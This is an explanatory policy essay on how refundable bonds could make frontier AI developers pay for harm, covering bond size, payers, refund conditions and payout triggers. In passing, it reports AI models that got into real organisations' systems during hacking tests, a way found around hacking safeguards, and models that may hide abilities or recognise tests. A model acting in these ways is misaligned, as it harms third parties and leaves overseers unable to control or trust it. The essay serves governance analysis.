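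Giving large companies a discount on their bonds makes some sense, because they can usually pay for their own cleanup, and in Texas they had better environmental records than small ones. But they also have the most to clean up, so if one fails, the bill may be more than a state can manage. Their lower chance of failure is a reason for a smaller bond, but not for a full exemption, which would make sense only if they could never fail.

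The last fault is that regulators return the money too early. A coal company can get its whole bond back five or ten years after its final seeding if the site meets the legal standards then. Polluted water can appear later, or keep flowing for decades, and by then the regulator has no bond to draw on. Holding every bond for decades would avoid this, but it would tie up money for safe sites. It would also give companies little reason to finish any part of the work early, as with BLM's statewide bonds.

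A large oil company can sell an ageing well to a small one, which then becomes responsible for the bond. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) can still hold the seller liable for cleanup obligations that arose before BLM approved the transfer, but not for later ones. This helps if the seller still exists and has money, but BLM may have to establish which obligations arose under which owner before anyone pays.

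## Who would post a bond on an AI model, and how large it would be

A mining bond has an obvious payer, because one company holds the permit. The regulator can base the amount on what a contractor would charge to restore the land. With an AI model, several companies may have contributed to the same incident, and nobody knows in advance what the repair would cost.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete design for a refundable bond on frontier models. Two papers from 2026 come closest, but both deal with AI agents, and on a much smaller scale.

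### Collateral for a single job

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of payment rules for people who hire an AI agent, particularly when the agent has to handle their money before anyone can check its work.

In the paper's example, a user called Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The agent's provider agrees to do it for $2. Andy pays the $2 into escrow, where a third party holds it until the job is done. An underwriter, which works much like an insurer, offers to cover the job if Andy pays a premium of 20 cents and the provider puts up $1 as collateral. The agent then receives the $10, makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.

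An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If they match, the provider gets its fee and its $1 back. If the agent sent the money to the wrong account, Andy gets the fee back and can claim for the lost $10, up to an agreed limit. The provider may lose its $1, and the underwriter pays the rest. If the provider refuses to post collateral, Andy can still go ahead, but without cover.

The $1 is a refundable bond in miniature. Its size depends on how likely the job is to go wrong. In a simulation of the scheme, Hua and colleagues set the collateral with an S-shaped curve:

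Collateral = money at stake / (1 + exp(−s × (p − m)))

Here p is the underwriter's estimate of the probability of failure, m is the probability at which the provider must put up half the money at stake, and s is how steeply the requirement rises around that point. With m at 20% and s at 10, one of the combinations tested, the provider must post $182 in collateral for a $1,000 job with a 5% chance of failure, and $881 if the chance is 40%.

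The simulation covered 5,000 jobs with an average failure probability of 15%. When the underwriter charged premiums equal to its expected loss, users lost 61% less than they would have without the scheme, but the underwriter went broke. When it charged twice as much, it stayed solvent, but fewer users bought cover and the reduction in losses fell to 24%. The collateral requirement also stopped some of the riskier jobs from going ahead.

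We can't use the simulation to estimate how many real companies would refuse to post collateral, because Hua and colleagues had to assume the refusal rate. They gave providers a 90% chance of posting a negligible amount and a 10% chance of posting the full value of the job.

The scheme suits currency exchange because a bank receipt settles a claim quickly and the loss is easy to value. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that defamation, loss of privacy and psychological harm have no agreed value in money. The scheme also protects only the customer. In the gym incident, Andrew got the place he had asked for, and the person who lost it could not have claimed because they had no agreement with anyone.

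### A bond that caps liability

In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose that the company deploying an agent post a bond, and that the people affected vote on whether the agent may run. They vote by contributing units of a special currency for or against it. The scheme calculates each side's strength by adding the square roots of its contributions and squaring the total. Five supporters who contribute 4 units each have a strength of (5 × 2)² = 100, while a single objector who contributes 36 units has a strength of 36. The supporters win with only 20 units because there are more of them.

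If the supporters win by a large enough margin, the agent gets a licence to use a limited amount of computing power for a set period. Separate safety tests cap that amount, and no vote can raise the cap. Afterwards a verifier decides whether the agent has done harm, and anyone can challenge the finding. If a finding of harm stands, the deployer loses the bond, which goes to the people harmed.

In return, the scheme caps the deployer's liability at the amount of the bond, unless the agent acted outside its licence, in which case there is no cap. Chandra and colleagues see the cap as the main reason a company might accept the scheme willingly.

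The cap makes the size of the bond critical, but the model does not specify that size, so whoever designs the scheme must choose it. In the earlier illustration, a company with $1,000 million in assets faced a possible $1,000 million accident and spent $32 million on precaution. If the company posts a $300 million bond and the law caps its liability at that amount, it spends only $8 million, so the bond has made it less careful than it would have been without one. A cap is safe only if the bond covers roughly the worst harm the agent could cause.

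In the model, the bond compensates only people who contributed against the agent and then suffered harm, so victims who supported the agent or never heard about the vote get nothing from it.

Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from the scheme, since they think safety limits should override any vote in those cases. Their good candidates include an agent that allocates resources on a city's electricity grid, where the people affected are a definite group and it is easy to tell whether the power stayed on. They rate general consumer chatbots as a poor fit. A frontier model that strangers all over the world use for every purpose largely lacks both a definite group of affected people and an easy test of success.

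### Developer, host, deployer or user

| Possible payer | What it can do about harm | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the model, correct it, withdraw a hosted version | May know little about how a business customer uses it |
| Cloud host | Cut off the computing power | Did not build the model and may not know what it is doing |
| Business deployer | Limit what the agent may do and check its work | Often too small to pay for serious harm |
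| User | Give careful instructions | Usually knows least and has least money |

The developer is the best choice to post a bond covering serious harm. It can correct a fault for all users at once, at least in a hosted model, and there are few enough developers for a regulator to deal with each one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that S.B. 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, covers about five to eight companies. If each posted $1 billion, the regulator would hold $5 billion to $8 billion. Requiring bonds from business customers would create far more bonds to manage. Anthropic alone has more than 11,900 customers that pay it $100,000 or more, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*.

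*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a broader case for regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. Some of the dangers it describes, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems, arise inside the company and have little to do with any one model's properties. A bond on the developer could cover these dangers even if a bond on a released model might not.

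A rich developer could try to avoid the bond by putting its models in a subsidiary with no money. S.B. 53 partly addresses this problem by counting affiliates' revenue toward its $500 million threshold for a "large frontier developer" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A bond law would need a similar rule, and should probably also let the regulator claim against the parent company.

Cloud hosts have plenty of money and can switch off a model that runs on their machines. But making them post a bond would give them a reason to inspect their customers' private work, or to turn away anyone who looked risky. Some hosts already have money at risk. Ehsan notes that Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. A bond on hosts would make more sense when the model is open-weight and its developer is abroad or out of business.

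Business deployers are closest to the harm, and they decide how much freedom to give an agent. But many couldn't pay a large court judgment. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that systematic errors by an AI legal service could do damage far beyond the provider's assets. A human lawyer who misreads a deadline harms one client, but software could give 10,000 tenants the same wrong deadline. If each lost $5,000, the total loss would be $50 million, enough to bankrupt most start-ups. The paper recommends liability insurance for AI legal service providers.

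The developer could pay first, out of the bond, without having to bear every loss in the end. It could then recover money from a deployer that had ignored its instructions or removed its safeguards, and the victims would not have to wait while the two companies argued. The developer could also try to recover money from careless users, though few of them could pay much.

### One bond per developer, or a deposit on every use

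Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to require a bond for each model release or one bond covering all of a developer's models. A single bond avoids two problems. First, a bond for each release could have the same trigger as S.B. 53, which already requires a report whenever a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one. A safety fix might count as a substantial modification, and developers would have a good reason to put off a fix that required another $1 billion. Second, Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software, so it may be hard to say which model's bond should pay.

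Revenue is easier to measure than risk, but it can change without a matching change in risk. According to Ehsan's figures, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to September 2026. A bond equal to 1% of annualised revenue would have grown from $55 million to $680 million, but there is no reason to think the danger also grew twelvefold. A developer that gives away an open-weight model might have almost no revenue and so owe almost nothing.

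The size of the bond depends on how revenue is defined. Anthropic also publishes a "run rate", which it calculates by multiplying its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12. The run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, which would make the bond $810 million. A regulator would do better to use audited revenue for a full year.

Charging for each agent would be harder still. Software can start a thousand copies of an agent and shut them down a minute later, so the size of the bond would depend on how the developer chose to count them.

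The closest equivalent to a bottle deposit would be a small charge on every use of a model, or on every token (a short piece of text that developers count to measure use). Suppose people use a model 10 billion times a year, and one of those uses leads to $1 billion of harm. The harm averages 10 cents per use, so a regulator might charge a 10-cent deposit and refund it after every harmless use. It would refund all but one of the deposits, leaving 10 cents to cover $1 billion of harm.

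A flat deposit suits bottles because each one does about the same small amount of harm. With AI, nearly all the harm comes from a tiny share of uses, and nobody could afford a deposit large enough to cover it. If the regulator kept all 10 billion deposits, it would have the full $1 billion, but the charge would then be a levy because nobody would get a refund.

Checking would also cost $100 million a year, even at one cent per use, and a quick check would miss harm that took months to appear. Somebody planning a cyberattack would not care about losing a 10-cent deposit. And if a system could reliably recognise the one disastrous request as it came in, the developer could block it instead of relying on a deposit.

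A deposit on each job can still work where the possible loss is limited and someone can verify the result soon afterwards, as in Andy's currency exchange. For a frontier model as a whole, one large bond per developer makes more sense.

### Three ways to set the amount

Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident. Some experts also think it could cause one costing $50 billion, but nobody can say how likely that is. A regulator could set the bond in at least three ways:

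| Basis for the bond | Amount |
|---|---|
| Worst credible harm | $50 billion |
| Expected harm from the known risk | $10 million |
| Legal threshold for a catastrophe | $1 billion |

For risks nobody can estimate, Perrings would set the bond at the worst credible harm. This gives the strongest protection, but hardly any company could post it. Even Anthropic, which had $146.6 billion in liquidity at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), would have to hand over a third of that to post a $50 billion bond. The figure also depends on whom the regulator asks. One expert might say $50 billion and another $5 trillion, and there would be no accident record to decide between them.

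A bond set at the expected harm would be too small. If a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, the bond would be $10 million. The developer's expected loss would then be only $100,000 a year, which gives it very little reason to prevent the accident. Expected harm is a suitable basis for a charge the company pays every year whether or not there is an accident, such as a levy or an insurance premium. A bond pays out only after the harm has happened, so it has to be much closer to the actual cost.

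Expected harm can still work as the basis for a bond's size when harms are small and frequent. If a developer's agents wrongly cancel about 10,000 bookings a year and each mistake costs somebody $50, a $500,000 bond would cover a typical year.

The third method uses a number that lawmakers have already chosen. S.B. 53 uses the same figures for a catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act bill: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The incident must also involve certain behaviour by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control.

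This threshold wasn't meant to set the size of a bond, and it's an odd fit for that purpose. An incident counts as catastrophic on the property test only if it does more than $1 billion in damage, so a $1 billion bond would never cover all the damage from such an incident. The law doesn't set a dollar value for deaths. If courts awarded $10 million for each one, damages would total $510 million for 51 deaths, well within the bond, but $5 billion for 500.

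The figure is also somewhat arbitrary. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the vetoed S.B. 1047 set its damage threshold at $500 million. California's lawmakers doubled that number within about a year, presumably not because of new evidence about the cost of AI accidents.

Even so, the legal threshold is probably the best starting point of the three. The largest developers can afford it, it is big enough to pay for a serious emergency response, and a developer can't reduce it by commissioning a reassuring study. As the earlier illustration showed, a bond can do a lot of good without covering all the harm.

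Lawmakers would have to update it, though. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends ways to revise both the numbers and the things they measure. S.B. 53 follows this advice only in part. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the law does not require it to review the $1 billion damage figure. At 3% inflation, a $1 billion bond would be worth about $550 million in today's money after 20 years. The old minimum bonds on American oil wells lost most of their value to inflation.

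### What a $1 billion bond would cost the developer

Suppose a developer raises $1 billion from investors who expect a return of 10% a year, and posts the money as a bond. The regulator holds it in government debt that pays 4%. The developer needs to earn $100 million a year for its investors, but the bond earns $40 million.

Yearly cost if the developer keeps the interest = $1 billion × (10% − 4%) = $60 million

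Yearly cost if it does not = $1 billion × 10% = $100 million

The $40 million difference is what a response fund could receive if the law sent the interest there.

For a leading developer, either cost is small. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, so the bond would cost it between 0.09% and 0.15% of annual revenue, or eight to thirteen hours' worth. The whole $1 billion is between five and six days' revenue. It is also about 1.4% of the $70 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on computing and infrastructure over the next 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

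Revenue is not profit, and Nolan reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. But the bond would cost at most $25 million a quarter, which would be very small compared with that $1.5 billion change.

#### Whether safe collateral really costs 10%

There is a good objection to these figures. Investors expect 10% from an AI developer because its business is risky. Government debt is not, so a developer that puts $1 billion into it becomes a slightly safer company, and its investors should accept a slightly lower return overall. The fair return on that particular $1 billion is then about 4%. If the developer keeps the interest, the bond costs it almost nothing, and if it doesn't, the cost is $40 million instead of $100 million. (This leaves aside the chance of forfeiting the bond. That is a real cost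 to the company, but it is also the point of the bond.)

The objection is strong for a company like Anthropic. A developer with $146.6 billion in liquidity probably keeps a good part of it in safe investments, though the total also includes a credit line, which earns nothing until the company draws on it. Moving $1 billion of those investments into a regulator's account would barely change what they earn. The developer would lose the freedom to spend the money in an emergency, which is worth something, but surely not $60 million a year.

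A company short of cash, by contrast, may be unable to raise another $1 billion on reasonable terms, because outsiders can't easily tell whether it is a good company with a temporary shortage or a bad one about to fail. It then has to fund the bond with money it would have spent on computing power, researchers or safety testing. If that spending would have earned 10%, the company does lose 10%, and if it would have earned 30%, the bond costs more than the example suggests.

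A surety might help. At the premiums Boyd found for environmental bonds, a $1 billion guarantee would cost $10 million to $30 million a year. But a surety would probably charge a young AI company more, or ask for most of the $1 billion as collateral, which the company would still have to set aside itself.

#### What the bond adds for a rich developer

The bond would have the least effect on the behaviour of the developers that could post it most easily, because a court could already take $1 billion from them. For a company like Anthropic, the bond would mainly make the money available sooner, if the rules allowed a quick payout.

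A bond would matter more if the company later got into trouble. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, about six times its liquidity, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If demand for AI collapsed, suppliers and lenders would compete with accident victims for whatever was left. A bond would keep $1 billion from those suppliers and lenders, provided the law protected it in bankruptcy. American coal companies also looked able to pay for their own cleanup until several failed within a year.

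### Small developers and the case for scaling by capability

A flat $1 billion bond would weigh very differently on companies of different sizes:

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost if it keeps the interest | Cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 12% of revenue | 20% of revenue |
| $5 billion | 1.2% | 2% |
| $68 billion | 0.09% | 0.15% |

A company at the bottom of the table just reaches S.B. 53's revenue threshold, and the bond would equal two years of its revenue. The federal FRONTIER Act bill would cover smaller developers, with as little as $50 million in revenue over three years. For a developer that size, one year of the bond would cost more than its revenue for all three years.

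A bond like this could entrench the few companies already at the frontier. They might welcome it, since $60 million a year is a cheap way to keep out competitors. With fewer developers, customers would probably face higher prices and have less choice, and the public would depend more on the safety decisions of a few firms.

California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and S.B. 53 places its heaviest duties on companies above the revenue threshold. But the legislature also acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. Exempting small developers from a bond would leave out the companies most likely to be judgment-proof, which are the ones a bond is meant for.

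Economists have not settled whether requiring such companies to hold a minimum amount of assets is the best approach. Trout cites research that compares this requirement with compulsory insurance, and the better choice depends on whether a company has more control over the likelihood of an accident or its severity. An AI developer has some control over both, because better testing makes an accident less likely and releasing a model to a few customers at first limits the damage it can do.

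Scaling the bond by what a model can do would be fairer than a flat amount or an exemption for small companies. A start-up whose model can summarise documents but can't help anyone attack a power grid would post little or nothing. A company of any size whose model could give expert help with a biological weapon would post the full $1 billion. Scaling would also give developers a reason to remove dangerous abilities that their customers don't need.

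The hard part is measuring capability. S.B. 53 uses computing power as a substitute, and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan show how this can miss capable models. S.B. 1047, which was vetoed, also relied on training compute. Soon after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which does better on hard problems when it has more time to work on them. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. S.B. 53 counts the computing power that a developer uses for later training, such as fine-tuning, but not what the model uses when it answers a question.

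Counting the operations is difficult. A developer may restart a training run that failed halfway, or use one model to produce training data for another, and the law would have to specify whether the failed run and the data generation count. With a $1 billion bond at stake, companies would argue for whichever answer kept them below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead decide which companies to regulate by how much they spend on AI research or computing power. Accountants can check that spending, and it is a sensible way to choose who falls under a law, but it is less suitable for setting the size of a bond. A developer that doubled its spending on safety research would have to post a larger bond. If the law excluded safety spending, every developer would try to label its research as safety work.

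Testing models directly would be better. S.B. 53 requires large developers to explain how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and allows them to use several tiers. A regulator could require a larger bond for each higher tier. But the developers define these tiers themselves, and a bond would give them a reason to set the top threshold too high for any model to reach, or to test their models less thoroughly. Somebody else would have to define the tiers and run the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, so the first version of the tiers would contain mistakes.

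The amount should also rise gradually. If it jumped from nothing to $1 billion at a single test score, developers would aim for a score just below it. The simulation by Hua and colleagues gives some support for a gradual increase. Their collateral requirement reduced failures by about 31% when it started at low levels of risk and rose slowly, but by as little as 7% when it started at higher levels and rose steeply.

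Scaling the bond by capability would not help a small developer with a dangerous model. The developer would still owe $1 billion and would have to find a surety or a richer partner, or not release the model. That is hard on a company that has done nothing wrong, but if it can't pay for the harm its model might do, and nobody who has examined the model will guarantee payment, the public would bear the risk.

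## When the bond would be returned, and who could claim on it

A bottle deposit is settled when the customer returns the empty bottle, but an AI model has no equivalent event. After a developer stops offering a model, the harm it has already done remains, and some of that harm may not have been discovered yet. Lawmakers would have to choose which event triggers the return of the bond.

Regulators could return the bond after a fixed period without a serious incident, when the developer withdraws the model, or when the model passes an audit. They could also return it in stages, as coal regulators do.

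| Refund condition | What the regulator observes | How a developer could game it | Harm it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed period without a qualifying incident | Incident reports and claims | Avoid looking for incidents, or keep quiet about them | Harm that surfaces after the period ends |
| Withdrawal of the model | Whether customers can still use it | Relaunch nearly the same model under a new name | Harm already done, and copies the developer doesn't control |
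| Passed audit | Test results and internal documents | Train the model to do well on the tests, or pick a lenient auditor | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Staged release | Any of the above, one stage at a time | Finish the easy stages and neglect the last | Late harm that exceeds what is left of the bond |

### A fixed period without an incident

Returning the bond after a fixed period is cheap to administer, because the regulator doesn't have to assess the model. But a few years without a serious accident are weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose the regulator initially thinks a model is equally likely to have a 1% or a 10% chance of a serious accident each year. The safer model would have a 97% chance of getting through three years without one, and the more dangerous model would have a 73% chance. After three years without an accident, the regulator should still think there is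 a 43% chance that the model is the more dangerous kind. After ten years, that chance would still be 28%.

This matters less if the period is meant to keep money available until most claims have arrived. The right length then depends on how long harm takes to surface, which can be a long time. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the computer systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking abilities. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the company found the cases in a review of more than 141,000 test transcripts, and that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything.

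That search missed a fourth case. It happened in January, but Anthropic disclosed it only in September, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. The company has since searched 481 million transcripts and found no others. If a six-month refund period had started in January, it would have ended with the fourth case still undiscovered. (These incidents happened in testing and probably would not have cost Anthropic a bond, since nobody appears to have suffered serious harm. But a worse incident could be just as hard to find.)

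Harm that stays hidden until after the refund also weakens the company's incentive to prevent accidents. In the earlier example, a company that stood to lose $1,000 million after an accident spent $32 million on precautions. If only 60% of accidents were discovered before the refund, it would expect to lose $600 million per accident. It would then spend $22 million on precautions, and the probability of an accident would rise from 2% to 3.3%.

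A longer period would cover more of these cases, but each extra year could cost a developer short of cash $60 million to $100 million at the rates in the last section's example.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable and Mythos, two of the most capable hosted models. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. The models were unavailable for almost three weeks. According to press reports cited by the firm, an American company had told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities.

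On 26 June the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic then restored global access to Fable 5.

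Withdrawal is quick and easy to observe, at least for a hosted model. On the day of the order, Anthropic announced that it was disabling the models, and any customer could check that it had. But the withdrawal was temporary. If the law had refunded bonds on withdrawal, the government would have owed Anthropic its $1 billion on 12 June and had to collect it again on 1 July. A developer could also exploit such a rule by retiring a model and launching a near copy the next day.

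Withdrawal also does not undo what has already happened. Somebody who had used the models on 11 June to find a flaw in a bank's software would still have known about it on 13 June. If thieves had copied the model's parameters, switching off the developer's servers would not have affected their copy.

It would make more sense to start the refund period when a model is permanently withdrawn than to end it then. The regulator might hold the bond for another three years, during which people could still make claims. A refund would rarely persuade a leading developer to retire a profitable model, though, because the bond costs so little compared with its revenue.

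A forced withdrawal should not automatically make the developer forfeit its bond either. The government did not publish the June order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court. The order showed that officials were worried about what the models could do, but not that the models had harmed anyone. If it had also made Anthropic forfeit a $1 billion bond, the company would have had good reason to fight it in court before switching anything off.

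### Whether an open-weight bond could ever come back

Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once they have released it, so they would never get back a bond that was refundable only on withdrawal. A $1 billion bond would therefore be a levy of that amount, payable on release.

The regulator could instead return the bond after a long fixed period. Suppose it held $1 billion for 20 years and kept the interest. If safe investments pay 4% a year, $1 billion returned in 20 years is worth about $456 million today, so the bond would in effect cost the developer about $544 million. If the developer kept the interest, it would lose much less, but it would still need to find the $1 billion at the start, and many developers of open-weight models have little revenue.

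Another possibility is to return the bond when the model is obsolete. A model that could help with a cyberattack in 2026 may be of little use to attackers in 2032, if defenders have fixed the flaws it can find or if anyone can download a better model. But a model that is better for attackers is also more dangerous, so a developer would get its money back sooner if its competitors released riskier models.

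The refund date also has little effect on the developer's behaviour after release, because by then the developer can do little. Almost all of the incentive applies before release, when the developer decides how thoroughly to test the model and whether to publish the parameters at all. A bond held for ten or twenty years could discourage a reckless release, but it could also discourage a harmless one that would have been useful to researchers and small companies, which is another reason to scale the bond to the model's capabilities.

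### An audit in place of a waiting period

An audit might find a danger before it harms anyone, whereas during a waiting period the danger would come to light only after it had caused harm. An audit would also let a careful developer get its money back sooner.

Auditors don't yet have much to check against. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or disprove. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish their models' scores on behavioural tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

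An October 2026 review shows how difficult it would be to turn an expert opinion into a refund. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training.

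They also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic would have passed this audit if the law required only the auditor's best guess, but not if it required confidence. Under a best-guess standard, a developer whose methods had missed a serious risk would get its bond back as readily as a developer with a safe model. Under a confidence standard, developers might never get their bonds back, given the state of the science. The verdict was favourable mainly because the models had limited capabilities, so a pass would be out of date as soon as the developer released a more capable model.

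Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Ordinary mistakes can also go unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the report, points to an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, for known chemical and biological weapons. An auditor who relied on the company's description of its safeguards halfway through that period would have passed a safeguard that wasn't fully working.

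#### Who chooses the auditor

The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster.

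METR had seen the evidence behind the redactions and could publish its main conclusions, so the redactions don't make those conclusions wrong. Redactions would be a bigger problem in a dispute over a bond, because a victim who objected to a refund could not check the evidence, and a court would have to see it in private.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The critique is harsh on an organisation that volunteers this information and has published unwelcome findings. But Gyges is right about authority, and the problem would matter more with $1 billion at stake, so a regulator should choose the auditor and guarantee its access.

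Even then, using audits to adjust the size of the bond would be safer than using them to decide whether to return it. If an auditor wrongly lowers a bond from $1 billion to $800 million, most of the money is still available when someone discovers the mistake.

### Returning the money in stages

Suppose that each year after a developer withdraws a model, half of the remaining undiscovered harm comes to light. The regulator could also halve the bond each year, reducing a $1 billion bond to $500 million after one year and $125 million after three. The bond would then shrink as claims became less likely, but a late claim could still be large. If somebody discovered $1 billion of harm just after the third year, the bond would cover an eighth of it. Mining regulators have the same problem when polluted water appears after they have returned a coal company's bond.

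It would be better to return a small part of the bond early and hold most of it for longer. For example, the developer might get back $200 million when it retires a model for good and $800 million three years later. This would give it some reward for retiring the model while keeping most of the money available for claims during those three years.

Returning the bond in stages is less useful if each developer posts one bond for all its models, which the last section found more practical than a bond for each release. A developer that stays at the frontier always has a dangerous model on the market. By the time it retires a model, it has usually released a more capable one, so the required amount would hardly ever fall. Similarly, when companies drilled on federal land under statewide bonds, the government kept each bond until the company had cleaned up its last well.

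For the leading developers, then, the bond would be more or less permanent. They would get it back only if they left the business or if regulators decided that their kind of model was less dangerous than first feared. The bond would otherwise influence them through the fear of losing it, so the rules on forfeiture would matter more than the rules on refunds.

### What would release the money to somebody else

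A trigger is the defined event that releases money from a bond or fund. AI Frontiers compares three triggers for catastrophe bonds, and lawmakers would have the same choice with a refundable bond. The bond could pay out after a court judgment, after a measurable event, or once industry-wide losses from AI pass a set level.

A court judgment is the most accurate of these and the slowest. Seven of the California lawsuits against OpenAI were filed in November 2025, and more than a year later the parties were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product. A bond that paid out only after a judgment would protect victims if the developer went bankrupt in the meantime, but the money would come too late to pay for an emergency response.

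Money can be released within hours if the trigger is a measurable event. AI Frontiers gives the example of an AI system that gains access to more than a certain amount of resources on its own. It is hard to define a trigger that occurs in nearly every catastrophe and rarely otherwise.

Some false alarms are acceptable in an emergency response. Suppose a week of containment costs $20 million and prevents $200 million of harm, and one alarm in five is false. Five alarms would cost $100 million and prevent $800 million of harm. The case for paying quickly is weaker for compensation. If the same trigger immediately paid out $900 million, one payment in five would take that money from a developer that had done nothing wrong, and the developer might never recover it from the recipients.

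AI Frontiers suggests that a measurable event should move the money into escrow and a court should later confirm who is liable. That would keep the money safe from the developer's other creditors, but nobody could spend it in the first week. A refundable bond could immediately release a small part, perhaps up to $50 million, for containment and repair, and keep the rest in escrow until a court or tribunal ruled.

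An industry-wide index removes the need to decide which company's model caused a loss, but somebody must still decide which losses AI caused. It also does much less to make any one company careful. If ten developers share losses equally, a developer that causes a $1 billion accident forfeits $100 million, and its competitors forfeit the other $900 million. In the earlier illustration, a company that can lose only $100 million spends nothing on precautions. AI Frontiers proposes charging riskier developers more to make up for this weakness. An index is a poor choice for a refundable bond, whose main advantage is that each company's own money is at stake.

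### One accident with three contributors

Suppose a medical booking company builds an agent on a developer's hosted model. The developer recommends that a person approve any change to other patients' appointments, but the company skips this step to save staff time. A user asks the agent to get their mother a scan this week, whatever it takes. The agent rearranges the calendar and cancels 400 other scans. The developer's tests had shown that the model sometimes acted this way, but the developer released it anyway. Repairing the calendar costs $200,000, and late diagnoses cause another $5.8 million in harm.

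The user's request, the company's shortcut and the flaw in the model were all necessary for the accident, so asking who caused it produces three answers. A court would have to look at what each party could have foreseen and prevented. The company could have kept the approval step at little cost. Fixing the model would have cost far more, but would also have protected the customers of every other company that used it. The user probably had no idea that the agent could cancel other people's scans.

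Suppose a court decides after three years that the developer should bear 50% of the $6 million, the company 45% and the user 5%.

| Trigger | First week | After the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Court judgment | Nothing | $3 million from the bond. The patients have to collect the rest from the company and the user |
| Measurable event: an agent changes over 100 other people's records without approval | $200,000 to repair the calendar | Nothing more |
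| Industry-wide index | Nothing | Nothing, because $6 million is too small to matter |
| Event for repairs, judgment for compensation | $200,000 | $5.8 million from the bond. The developer can try to recover $3 million from the other two |

The last arrangement is best for the patients, who don't have to pursue a small company that may have closed by then. It is worse for the developer, which will probably never recover the user's $300,000. But the developer can require business customers to carry insurance as a condition of its contracts, which the patients cannot do.

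The measurable event would also sometimes give the wrong result. A clinic moving to a new building might ask its agent to reschedule 400 patients, and people could disagree about whether the clinic had approved each change. To settle that, the regulator would need the agent's logs, the company's settings and the developer's test results, each held by someone it might incriminate. The law would have to require all of them to keep their records for at least as long as the bond lasts, and let the tribunal presume that any missing records would have counted against whoever should have kept them.

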